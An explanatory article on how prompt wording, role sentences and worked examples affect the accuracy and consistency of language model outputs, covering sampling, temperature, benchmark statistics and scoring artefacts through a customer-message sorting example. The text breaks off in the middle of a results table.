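# How prompt specificity, role instructions and worked examples affect the reliability of language model outputs

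## What a prompt contains and what counts as a reliable output

A prompt is all the text that a person or program gives a large language model before it answers. A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People steer these models mainly by writing, and rewording a request can change the answer. Anyone who writes a prompt decides, knowingly or not, how precisely to state the task, whether to tell the model to answer as some kind of expert, and how many examples of finished work to show it.

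*Prompts in the Wild* (2026) counted the techniques used in prompts that programmers had written into their software. Assigning the model a role was by far the most common, at over 45% of all instances, while examples of how to lay out the output made up about 3%. But popularity is weak evidence that a technique works, and knowing how a model gets from prompt to answer helps explain what each technique could do.

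### From prompt to output

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

The model takes in the prompt's tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* gives the example prompt "The dog jumped over the ...", for which the model gives "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03, with the rest spread over other words.

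A prompt can only shift the probabilities of the model's possible next words. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. If an earlier sentence puts the dog on a rooftop, for example, "ledge" should become more likely relative to "fence". Precise wording, roles and examples all work by shifting these probabilities.

The software could always take the most probable token, but more often it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Over a hundred runs, "fence" would come up about 77 times and "ledge" about 12. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

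A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and "fence" is about 6.4 times as likely as "ledge". At 0.5 that ratio grows to about 41, and at 2 it shrinks to about 2.5. At 0 the software takes the most probable token.

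Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, which Google describes as deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) attributes this mainly to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many people's requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks.

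Users can no longer set the temperature on the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* both tell developers to leave it out of their requests. The models still sample their outputs. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* specifies that Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0. Someone who sends the same prompt to such a model twice should expect at least the wording to differ. Many older experiments fixed the temperature at 0, and nobody can now repeat them under that condition on these models.

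### The parts of a prompt

The word "prompt" now usually means the entire text given to a language model. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses it in this sense and lists a prompt's components as a directive (the instruction or question), examples, output format, style, role and additional information. OpenAI used the word more narrowly when it developed GPT-3 in 2020. In the line "Translate English to French: llama", it called only "llama" the prompt and the rest a task description.

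Specificity is how fully a prompt states what its writer wants, including the steps, definitions, exceptions and form of the answer. An underspecified prompt omits requirements that matter, so several different outputs would satisfy it. A role instruction is a sentence that tells the model who to be, such as "you are an expert in biology". Papers also call this a persona prompt. A worked example, also called a demonstration, exemplar or shot, is an input together with the output wanted for it. If the example also includes the reasoning that leads to the answer, it is a worked solution.

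A "shot" is a worked example in a prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called a prompt zero-shot if it had an instruction and no worked examples, one-shot if it had one, and few-shot if it had as many as would fit. That was typically 10 to 100, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million. "Few-shot" now means a handful of worked examples, and "many-shot" means anything from dozens to thousands, so some of the prompts the GPT-3 paper called few-shot would count as many-shot today.

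Most applications also split the prompt by author. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the software sends it with every request. The user message holds what the user typed. OpenAI now calls the system prompt the "developer message", and its *Prompt engineering* compares that message to a function in a programming language and the user message to the values a program passes to it. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens with markers between them. If the two conflict, OpenAI wants its models to follow the source with more authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* ranks the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

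Guidance on where to put a role or a worked example is less settled. OpenAI's prompt engineering guide puts both in the developer message. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends keeping the role there but moving the examples to the user message.

### One task in five versions

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances wants to sort customer messages into four categories (billing, delivery, fault and other) so that each one reaches the right team. This message comes in:

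> The parcel came on Tuesday but the kettle inside is cracked. I want my money back.

The shop wants the label "fault", because the team that handles broken goods also arranges the refunds. A vague command would be:

> Sort this customer message.

That leaves out the categories, the shop's rule for broken goods and the form of the answer. The model might invent a label such as "complaint", write a paragraph of analysis or draft a reply to the customer, and each of these is a fair response to what the prompt asks. A specific command closes most of the gaps:

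> Sort the customer message below into exactly one of four categories: billing (charges, invoices, payments), delivery (late, lost or misdirected parcels), fault (items that arrive broken or stop working) or other (anything else). If an item is broken, choose fault, even if the customer asks for a refund. Answer with the category name only.

To turn this into a command with a role, the shop puts one sentence in front:

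> You are an experienced customer service manager.

The sentence contains nothing about kettles, refunds or categories, so if it changes the label, it does so through whatever the model learned in training to associate with people of that description.

The one-shot version goes back to the specific command without the role and places a single worked example between the command and the new message:

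> Message: My invoice lists two toasters and I bought one. Category: billing

The four-shot version adds three more:

> Message: The tracking page has not changed for nine days. Category: delivery
>
> Message: The mixer stopped working after a week. Please refund me. Category: fault
>
> Message: Do you sell gift cards? Category: other

The mixer message illustrates the shop's refund rule. Even with the vague command, these four worked examples would convey all the category names, the answer format and a strong hint of the rule. The toaster example alone would convey only the format and one of the four names.

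In a finished application, the system prompt would contain the command, the role and perhaps the examples, and each customer's text would be a user message.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much each of these additions matters depends on how developers trained the model. A base model, such as GPT-3, has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token. Given the vague command, it could well continue with another command of the same sort, since commands in its training data often appear in lists. Anthropic notes that base models are not inherently good at following instructions and often take a lot of skill to prompt. The four-shot prompt suits them better because, after four messages, each with its category, the most likely text to follow a fifth message is a category. To a base model, a role instruction is the opening of a document, not an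 order, and it makes some continuations more likely than others.

An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions, so it responds to a command by carrying it out. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several outputs and the training then favours outputs like the ones they ranked higher. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the change for the user as a move from "show the model some pattern" to "tell the assistant what you want". With this change, the wording of the command matters more, and worked examples matter less for a task as familiar as sorting messages.

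A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is made of ordinary tokens, which become part of the text the model uses to compute its answer. For the kettle message, the model can write that the customer mentions both a broken item and a refund, go back to the rule, and only then produce the label. The reasoning thus provides much of what a worked solution would. But chance also affects the reasoning, before the answer begins, so two runs may reason differently and end on different labels even when the answer is a single word.

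OpenAI compares a reasoning model to a senior co-worker who needs only a goal, and its non-reasoning GPT models to a junior co-worker who does best with explicit instructions. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were its reasoning models, recommends trying a prompt without worked examples first, while Google recommends always including some. Neither company supports its advice on examples with measurements.

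The leading models are now reasoning models by default. In Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on, and the user sets the effort level. GPT-6.2 has a similar effort setting. GPT-3 differs from these models in training as well as size, so a finding about worked examples from GPT-3 may not apply to them.

### What "reliable" can mean

A shop owner who asks for a reliable message sorter probably wants correct labels. Accuracy measures this as the share of outputs that match a known answer or meet a stated requirement. If staff have labelled 200 messages by hand and the model gives the same label on 180, its accuracy is 90%.

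Consistency is how far outputs agree when the same task is run again or worded differently, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that under the specific command a model gives the kettle message a probability of 0.6 for "billing", because the words "money back" pull it towards payments, and 0.4 for the correct label, "fault". At a temperature of 1, the sorter is right in about four runs out of ten, and the shop can see there is a problem because the label keeps changing. At 0.5, the share of correct labels falls to about 31%. At 0, the output is consistent but wrong, because the answer is "billing" every time, apart from the rounding effects. If the two probabilities were swapped, lowering the temperature to 0 would make the sorter always right. The shop therefore cannot tell from agreement between runs whether the label is correct.

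A sorter that answers "other" to every customer message is perfectly consistent, but it is correct only for the messages that belong in that category.

When each input has one right answer, a model that is always correct is also always consistent. A model that makes some errors may not be, since two runs over the same 200 messages can each score 90% but get a different 20 messages wrong, so that 40 labels differ between them. On open-ended tasks, even two good replies to the kettle customer could share hardly a sentence.

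Lowering the temperature only helps with repeats of an identical prompt. If the shop changes "Sort" to "Classify", or reorders the categories, the probabilities change and the most probable label may change too. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's results when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task.

The remaining sense of "reliable" concerns the request more than the output. Suppose the prompt names the four categories but says nothing about broken goods. "Fault" and "billing" are then both reasonable labels for the kettle message, and someone could argue for "delivery" because the kettle probably cracked on the way. Ten runs that all return "billing" would be consistent, but their accuracy depends on a rule that the owner knows and the prompt leaves out. Two new employees with the same instructions might also disagree. Brown and colleagues give the example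 of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which leaves both the format and the contents unclear. They add that even careful clarification may not fully settle what is wanted. If the shop scores the model against the owner's labels in such a case, it counts an omission in the prompt as an error by the model.

A model does not have to guess when the user's intent is unclear. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra may instead propose a next step and wait for confirmation. That is often the best response in a conversation, but software that expects one of four words cannot use it. The shop therefore has to decide what happens to cracked kettles before the first message arrives.

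## How the effect of a prompt on accuracy and consistency is measured

Suppose the model sorts 180 of the shop's 200 hand-labelled messages correctly with the specific command, and 184 with the role sentence added in front. The role may have helped, but the gain may also come from the messages in the test, the particular sentence the owner chose or the random draw of tokens.

### Accuracy under one prompt

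To measure accuracy, researchers usually run a prompt on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They score a correct output 1 and a wrong one 0, so the accuracy p is the mean score. The standard error shows how far a score on N questions typically lies from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The shop's score of 90% on 200 messages has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy between 86% and 94%. The 92% measured with the role instruction falls inside that range.

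This error bar does not include variation caused by the prompt's wording. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *State of What Art?* that BIG-bench and HELM, two widely used collections of benchmarks, gave each task a single instruction. Each published score therefore reflected a model's performance with just one of many possible wordings.

### Two prompts on the same questions

Comparing two separate error bars wastes information when both prompts face the same questions, since a hard question tends to be hard under both. A paired comparison subtracts the scores question by question. The difference is +1 if only the new prompt gets the question right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The gain is the mean of these differences. If a share c of the questions change correctness and the gain is small, its standard error is approximately

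SE = √(c / N)

If a new prompt changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1 / 500), or about 1.4 percentage points. A gain therefore has to reach about 2.8 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

Suppose that changing the prompt on a 500-question test turns 30 wrong answers right and 20 right answers wrong, a gain of 2 percentage points. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these 50 changes would be like a coin toss, and 50 tosses split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about one time in five. McNemar's test is based on this comparison and ignores the 450 questions whose results did not change. If 10% of results still changed, a gain of 2 points would need about 960 questions to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a gain of 1 point would need about 3,800.

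The shop's gain of four messages is even weaker evidence. If eight messages improved and four got worse, two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

Pairing helps more when the two sets of results are more similar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect for a model that solves half of the 164 programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. The same arithmetic applies to prompts, and two prompts given to one model should often produce more similar results than two different models do.

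### Many wordings of one task

Comparing two prompts tests only two wordings. The grid below shows invented results for four questions under three wordings of the same instruction, where 1 means a correct answer.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 75% |

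The simplest summary is the spread, which is the accuracy of the best prompt minus that of the worst, or 50 points here. Melanie Sclar and colleagues proposed this measure in 2023, according to *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The spread is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of prompts tried. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the spread averages about 6 points for ten prompts and about 10 for a hundred. Spreads are therefore not comparable between studies that tried different numbers of prompts.

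The standard deviation across wordings does not have this problem. It is about 20 points in the grid. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Flaw or Artifact?* to compare models across 12 wordings.

Small tests also add noise to both measures. If 200 wordings all had a true accuracy of 50%, and each was tested on its own random 100 questions, the best would score about 64% and the worst about 36% by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues tested roughly 200 wordings per task on 100 questions each, and they advise developers to check the best-scoring prompt on new questions.

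Which summary to use depends on who writes the prompts. The shop will pick one prompt and keep it, so accuracy under the best prompt matters most, once the shop has checked it on new messages. For a chatbot that takes requests from the public, the average is more relevant. Mizrahi and colleagues also combine the two:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

The grid has a maximum of 0.75 and an average of 0.5, which gives a combined score of 0.56. The gap between maximum and average can be much wider. Falcon-Instruct 7B, an open model from 2023, got 74% on a rhyming task with the best wording but averaged 17% across all wordings, for a combined score of 0.32.

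Worst-prompt accuracy suits uses where a failure has serious consequences. It can mean the accuracy of the worst single prompt, or the share of questions that the model gets right under every prompt. Both are 25% in the grid, but they can differ. If the model had got question 3 right under prompt B instead of question 1, accuracy under that prompt would still be 25%, but the model would have got no question right under all three prompts. Both measures tend to fall as researchers add wordings, just as the spread tends to grow.

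### Do the same models stay on top?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose a change of wording matters only if it changes the order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of K models under two prompts. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if two prompts rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. If the top two of four models swap places, it is 0.8. Hua and colleagues averaged this correlation over all pairs of prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues used a related measure, Kendall's W, which compares all the rankings at once and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

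The main study covered 16 instruction-tuned open models with at most 15 billion parameters, all from 2023 or earlier. It tested them on 25 tasks with machine-written rewordings of the prompts, and the model rankings agreed strongly across wordings on only two tasks. On 15 of the tasks, at least one pair of wordings produced rankings that disagreed more than they agreed. T0pp, for example, ranked first on one task under one wording and ninth under another.

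Rank correlation can be low even when effects are small, because a few questions can make models that are half a point apart swap places. It is best read with the differences in accuracy.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Consistency needs its own measures. Suppose the three columns of the grid were three runs of one prompt. The simplest measure is the share of questions with the same result in every run. Here it is 50%, because only questions 1 and 4 never change. Another measure is the share of pairs of runs that agree, averaged over the questions. All three pairs agree on questions 1 and 4, and one of the three agrees on each of questions 2 and 3, so the average is 67%.

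Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Half of all the results are correct, so two unrelated sets of results would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same formula works across wordings instead of runs.

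Measured consistency depends on whether runs must give the same answer or only match in being right or wrong. If one run labels the kettle message "billing" and another labels it "other", both are wrong, so they agree in correctness but not in the answer. The shop's staff would notice the different labels, because each sends the message to a different team.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how well a single run represents a model's usual behaviour on requests it might refuse. For each request, it took the majority label from 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B with different random seeds and temperatures. A single run matched that label 92.5% of the time, and the majority label from three runs matched it 95% of the time. These percentages do not measure whether the model was right to refuse.

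### Splitting the variance

Part of the variation in the grid comes from the questions, since question 1 is easy and question 4 is hard. The rest comes from changes of prompt. The law of total variance separates the two. If Y is the result in a randomly chosen cell,

Var(Y) = variance of the item means + mean of the within-item variances

where an item is a question. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, define a model's brittleness score as the second term divided by the total. To score a model on several benchmarks, they add up the second terms and the totals before dividing.

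In the grid, six of the twelve results are correct, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The means for the four questions are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their variance is 0.139. For a question with mean m, the variance across prompts is m(1 − m), which gives 0, 0.222, 0.222 and 0, with a mean of 0.111. These two parts add up to the total of 0.25. The brittleness score is 0.111 / 0.25 = 0.44, which means that 44% of the variation in correctness occurs between prompts on the same question.

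For right-or-wrong results, this score and Fleiss' kappa across the prompts can each be calculated from the other. With V prompts, κ = 1 − score × V / (V − 1), which here is 1 − 0.444 × 1.5 = 0.33.

A brittleness score can be high even when the choice of prompt barely affects accuracy. If a model gets 99 of 100 questions right under both of two prompts, and the last question right under only one, its accuracy differs by one percentage point between the prompts. Its brittleness score is still 0.50, because there is hardly any other variation to compare that difference with. This often happens with strong models on older benchmarks.

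The spread can also be zero when every result depends on the prompt. If two prompts each get a different one of two questions right, both have an accuracy of 50%, so the spread is zero, but the brittleness score is 1. A shop that looked only at accuracy would see no effect from rewording, even though the label on every message had changed.

### Rewording or sampling noise?

These calculations treat every change within a question as an effect of the prompt, but some of the changes come from sampling.

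Suppose the shop compares "Sort" with "Classify" on the kettle message, running each ten times. The model might give the correct label in four of the ten runs with each verb, or in eight runs with "Sort" and none with "Classify". It is right 40% of the time in both cases, so the variance is 0.24 in both. All of that variance comes from sampling in the first case, while in the second, 0.16 comes from the change of verb and 0.08 from sampling.

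With one run of each verb, the results would differ 48% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, so a single disagreement is poor evidence that the verb matters. Ten runs of each give much better evidence, though the results are still noisy. If the true rate is 40%, the count out of ten will often be three or five.

With repeated runs, the variance splits into differences between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same wording. Romanou and colleagues also derive this version, but they ran each wording only once. Their prompt component therefore includes any run-to-run variation, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of rewording.

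For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle. In these tests, run in December 2025, each model answered each of ten prompts 100 times. The researchers counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

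| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remainder comes from prompts that suited some models better than others. Repeating the same prompt accounted for about eight times as much variation in the number of ideas as changing the prompt did. With only one run per prompt, a researcher could easily have mistaken that noise for an effect of the prompt. Haase and colleagues compare this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were the thing they sampled. The 36% for originality reflects more than rewording, because five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model to avoid generic ideas.

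*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times on data science tasks. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) argues against any fixed number of runs and recommends continuing until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out. The decision to stop should depend on the width of the error bar, because someone who stops as soon as the new prompt is ahead will sometimes conclude that it is better when the prompts are equally good.

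Under a rule from Evan Miller (2024), further runs of each question add little once the variance between runs of the same question, averaged across questions and divided by the number of runs, is far below the variance of the question means. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) applies the rule by first running 100 questions ten times each.

Researchers should also keep the results for each question. Wang shows that adding up the variances of the individual questions estimates the noise between runs much more precisely than the common shortcut of running a benchmark five times and taking the standard deviation of the five totals. In a simulated benchmark with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

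Averaging over runs can help considerably in paired comparisons. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty, and the remaining variation is often mostly sampling noise, which averaging reduces. For HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Why a fair test needs several wordings

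A test with only one role sentence cannot show that role instructions help in general, no matter how many times it is run, because another role sentence might do worse. It can show only that this particular prompt works better with that sentence than without it.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error in an average score over N questions, V wordings and R runs. For one model at one temperature, it simplifies to

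Var(average) = σ²(question) / N + σ²(wording) / V + σ²(question × wording) / (N × V) + σ²(run) / (N × V × R)

The third term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Using more questions shrinks every term except the second, which shrinks only with more wordings.

Suppose the variance between questions is 0.16 and accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ignoring the last two terms, which are usually small, testing one wording on 500 questions gives a standard error of 2.7 points. Testing it on 5,000 questions reduces the error only to 2.1 points. Testing five wordings on the original 500 questions reduces it to 2.0 points, with half as many model calls as testing one wording on 5,000.

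The choice of wording adds more error when comparing two conditions, such as prompts with and without a role, than when measuring one, because each condition has its own wording error. With one independently written prompt per condition, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points even with unlimited questions. Using ten such prompts per condition reduces it to 0.9 points.

The shop could write ten versions of its command and run each with and without a role, which also lets it compare the two results for each wording. It should vary the role sentence too, or the test will measure the effect of only one role sentence. A fair test of worked examples likewise draws several different sets.

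A test of wording must compare prompts that ask for the same thing. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) lists a question about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet. A language model reworded it to ask for a "geographical location", and Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum, which counted as an error. The new question no longer asked for a city, so the test measured a loss of specificity as well as a change of wording.

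Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written rewordings by hand and found about 90% valid for one benchmark and 84% for another. Removing the invalid ones hardly changed how the models ranked. This suggests that invalid rewordings have little effect on averages over hundreds of wordings, but researchers who use only two or three should check each one.

### Testing many wordings cheaply

Testing 100 wordings of a prompt on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 answers, before any repeats. Most of those answers are unnecessary if only the average score across wordings matters. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated this average for four OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-3.5-Turbo, by picking a random wording for each question. One pass needs only as many answers as an ordinary evaluation but includes many wordings. They repeated the process 20 times to make the estimate more stable.

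An average does not reveal how bad the bad wordings are. PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, estimates the accuracy of every wording from a small part of the grid. With 2,000 answers, the cost of two ordinary evaluations in this example, it would test each wording on about 20 questions and each question with about two wordings. It then fits a model from educational testing, called item response theory, to the results:

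probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ describes how well the wording works and β how hard the question is. The method estimates both, so it can adjust for a wording that happened to be tested on 20 hard questions. A wording's score combines its real results on the tested questions with the predicted probabilities for the others.

The output is a distribution of accuracies across prompt wordings. Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they estimated these percentiles accurately for 100 wordings with as much computation as evaluating two wordings in full. They tested 15 open models that were current in 2024.

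The basic formula assumes that a better wording is better on every question. It can therefore estimate how accuracy varies across wordings, but it cannot identify questions the model gets wrong only under a particular wording. Finding those requires testing more combinations of questions and wordings.

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) built *DOVE*, a dataset of 250 million outputs from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied the phrasing, the option labels, the order of the options, the separators between them and whether the prompt included worked examples, which gave more than 6,500 prompts per question. They score each choice, such as using Roman numerals as labels, by averaging accuracy over all combinations of the other choices. By this measure, changing the phrasing alone moved Mistral's accuracy by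 up to 8 percentage points.

The researchers also used this grid to compare ways of finding a good prompt from a limited number of outputs. Choosing each component separately, such as the phrasing or the labels, by its average score across the prompts tried worked better than testing complete prompts and keeping the best one, which became reliable only after tens of millions of outputs. Each component's average draws on many prompts, so it is less affected by chance than a single prompt's score, which rests on few results and may be high by chance.

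Messing runs a small pilot, estimates each term of the error formula, and then spends the remaining budget where it reduces the error most. In a test on 200 MMLU questions, this meant using all the questions before adding wordings. At larger budgets, the error was about half that of an evaluation that used only one wording. Asking every question three times with the same wording produced the largest error, 1.6 to 2.4 times that of Messing's method.

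This is consistent with Wang's advice to average over runs. Messing was estimating a single score, where most of the variation comes from differences between questions, so adding a new question helps more than repeating an old one. A paired comparison uses the same questions for both conditions, which cancels much of that variation and makes repeats more valuable.

The best way to divide the budget will also depend on the task. In Messing's MMLU test, wording made little difference, with accuracy ranging only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In a test of whether answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were safe, wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of language model to grade the answers accounted for 44%.

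## Whether prompt sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points. They varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing around them, and whether letters or Roman numerals marked the options, but kept the instruction, the worked examples and their order the same.

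The FormatSpread study drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Its search method then used half its budget to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with different numbers of worked examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra worked examples did not remove the effect.

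Layout could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, another layout gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so small samples do not explain them.

A benchmark score depends on both the model that produces the answers and the software that reads them. A new prompt can make the model answer worse or make the software misread its answers, so these results, which looked like a weakness in the models, may come partly from the scoring.

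### How rigid scoring creates false sensitivity

Many benchmarks compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted options, such as A, B, C and D, and count the most probable one as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. This is called log-likelihood scoring, and Sclar and colleagues used a version of it for their main results.

Suppose the shop's software scores its message sorter by comparing only the probabilities the model gives each label as the first word of its answer. Under one wording, the model gives "fault" a probability of 0.7 for the kettle message and "billing" 0.2, so the software records "fault". Another wording makes the model likely to answer in a full sentence, so "The" gets 0.97, "billing" 0.02 and "fault" 0.01. The software then records "billing", even though the full sentence would have been "The category is fault".

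The alternative is to let the model write and then compare its text with the expected string. Exact matching accepts "fault" and rejects "This is a fault, because the kettle arrived cracked". If the form of an answer is unrelated to whether it is correct,

measured accuracy = true accuracy × share of answers in the expected form

A model that sorts items correctly 90% of the time scores 90% if every answer has the expected form. If a new wording leads it to include an explanation in 30% of its answers, and the scorer marks those answers wrong, the score drops 27 points to 63%, although the model sorts equally well under both prompts.

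Sclar and colleagues also scored outputs by checking whether they began with the expected answer, and got even larger spreads than with log-likelihoods.

The loss is real for a shop whose software accepts only the bare label, because a message isn't sent to any team when the model returns a paragraph instead of a category. But a more tolerant parser would fix that without changing the prompt or the model. The easiest way to check for this problem is to read some of the outputs that the software marked wrong.

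### The same models with a more tolerant scorer

In September 2025, Hua and colleagues tested how much of the prompt sensitivity would remain under better scoring. They used seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their twelve prompt templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and how they asked for an answer. Each model always chose its most probable token, which removed nearly all sampling noise.

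The tolerant scoring used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

The difference was greatest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so log-likelihood scoring put the model at chance level under its worst template, even though its written answers were mostly right. Qwen2 was an exception, as its scores varied little under either method.

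Model rankings became steadier too. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Under the old scoring, switching from lettered to numbered options reversed the order of all four.

The scorer does not have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer already simplified expressions and checked whether two forms were mathematically equal. Rank correlation was 0.96 with both the rules and the model judge. This is good evidence that the high correlation comes from accepting different forms of the same answer, rather than from an effect specific to model judges.

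Results were less reassuring on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, where the rank correlation among the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also graded 600 answers per benchmark, from one model answering 50 questions under all twelve templates. The table gives the share of questions the model got either right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
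|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |

Gemma 2's answers to 24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions changed between right and wrong depending on the template. People read the answers, so a parsing error cannot explain the changes. Gemma 2 was not simply guessing either. Its answers to the other 26 questions were consistently right or consistently wrong under all twelve templates, whereas a model that guessed afresh each time among four options would be that consistent on only about 3% of questions.

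Even on ARC-Challenge, results changed on 7 of the 50 questions, though average accuracy hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, which fits their averages and rankings much better than individual answers. A researcher comparing models can mostly ignore changes that cancel out, but they matter to someone who asks a single hard question and gets only one answer.

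### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with Brittlebench, which they revised in October 2026. They altered the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. Word-level changes include typos, missing function words and stray spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context includes a persona or an emotional appeal. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples.

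| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
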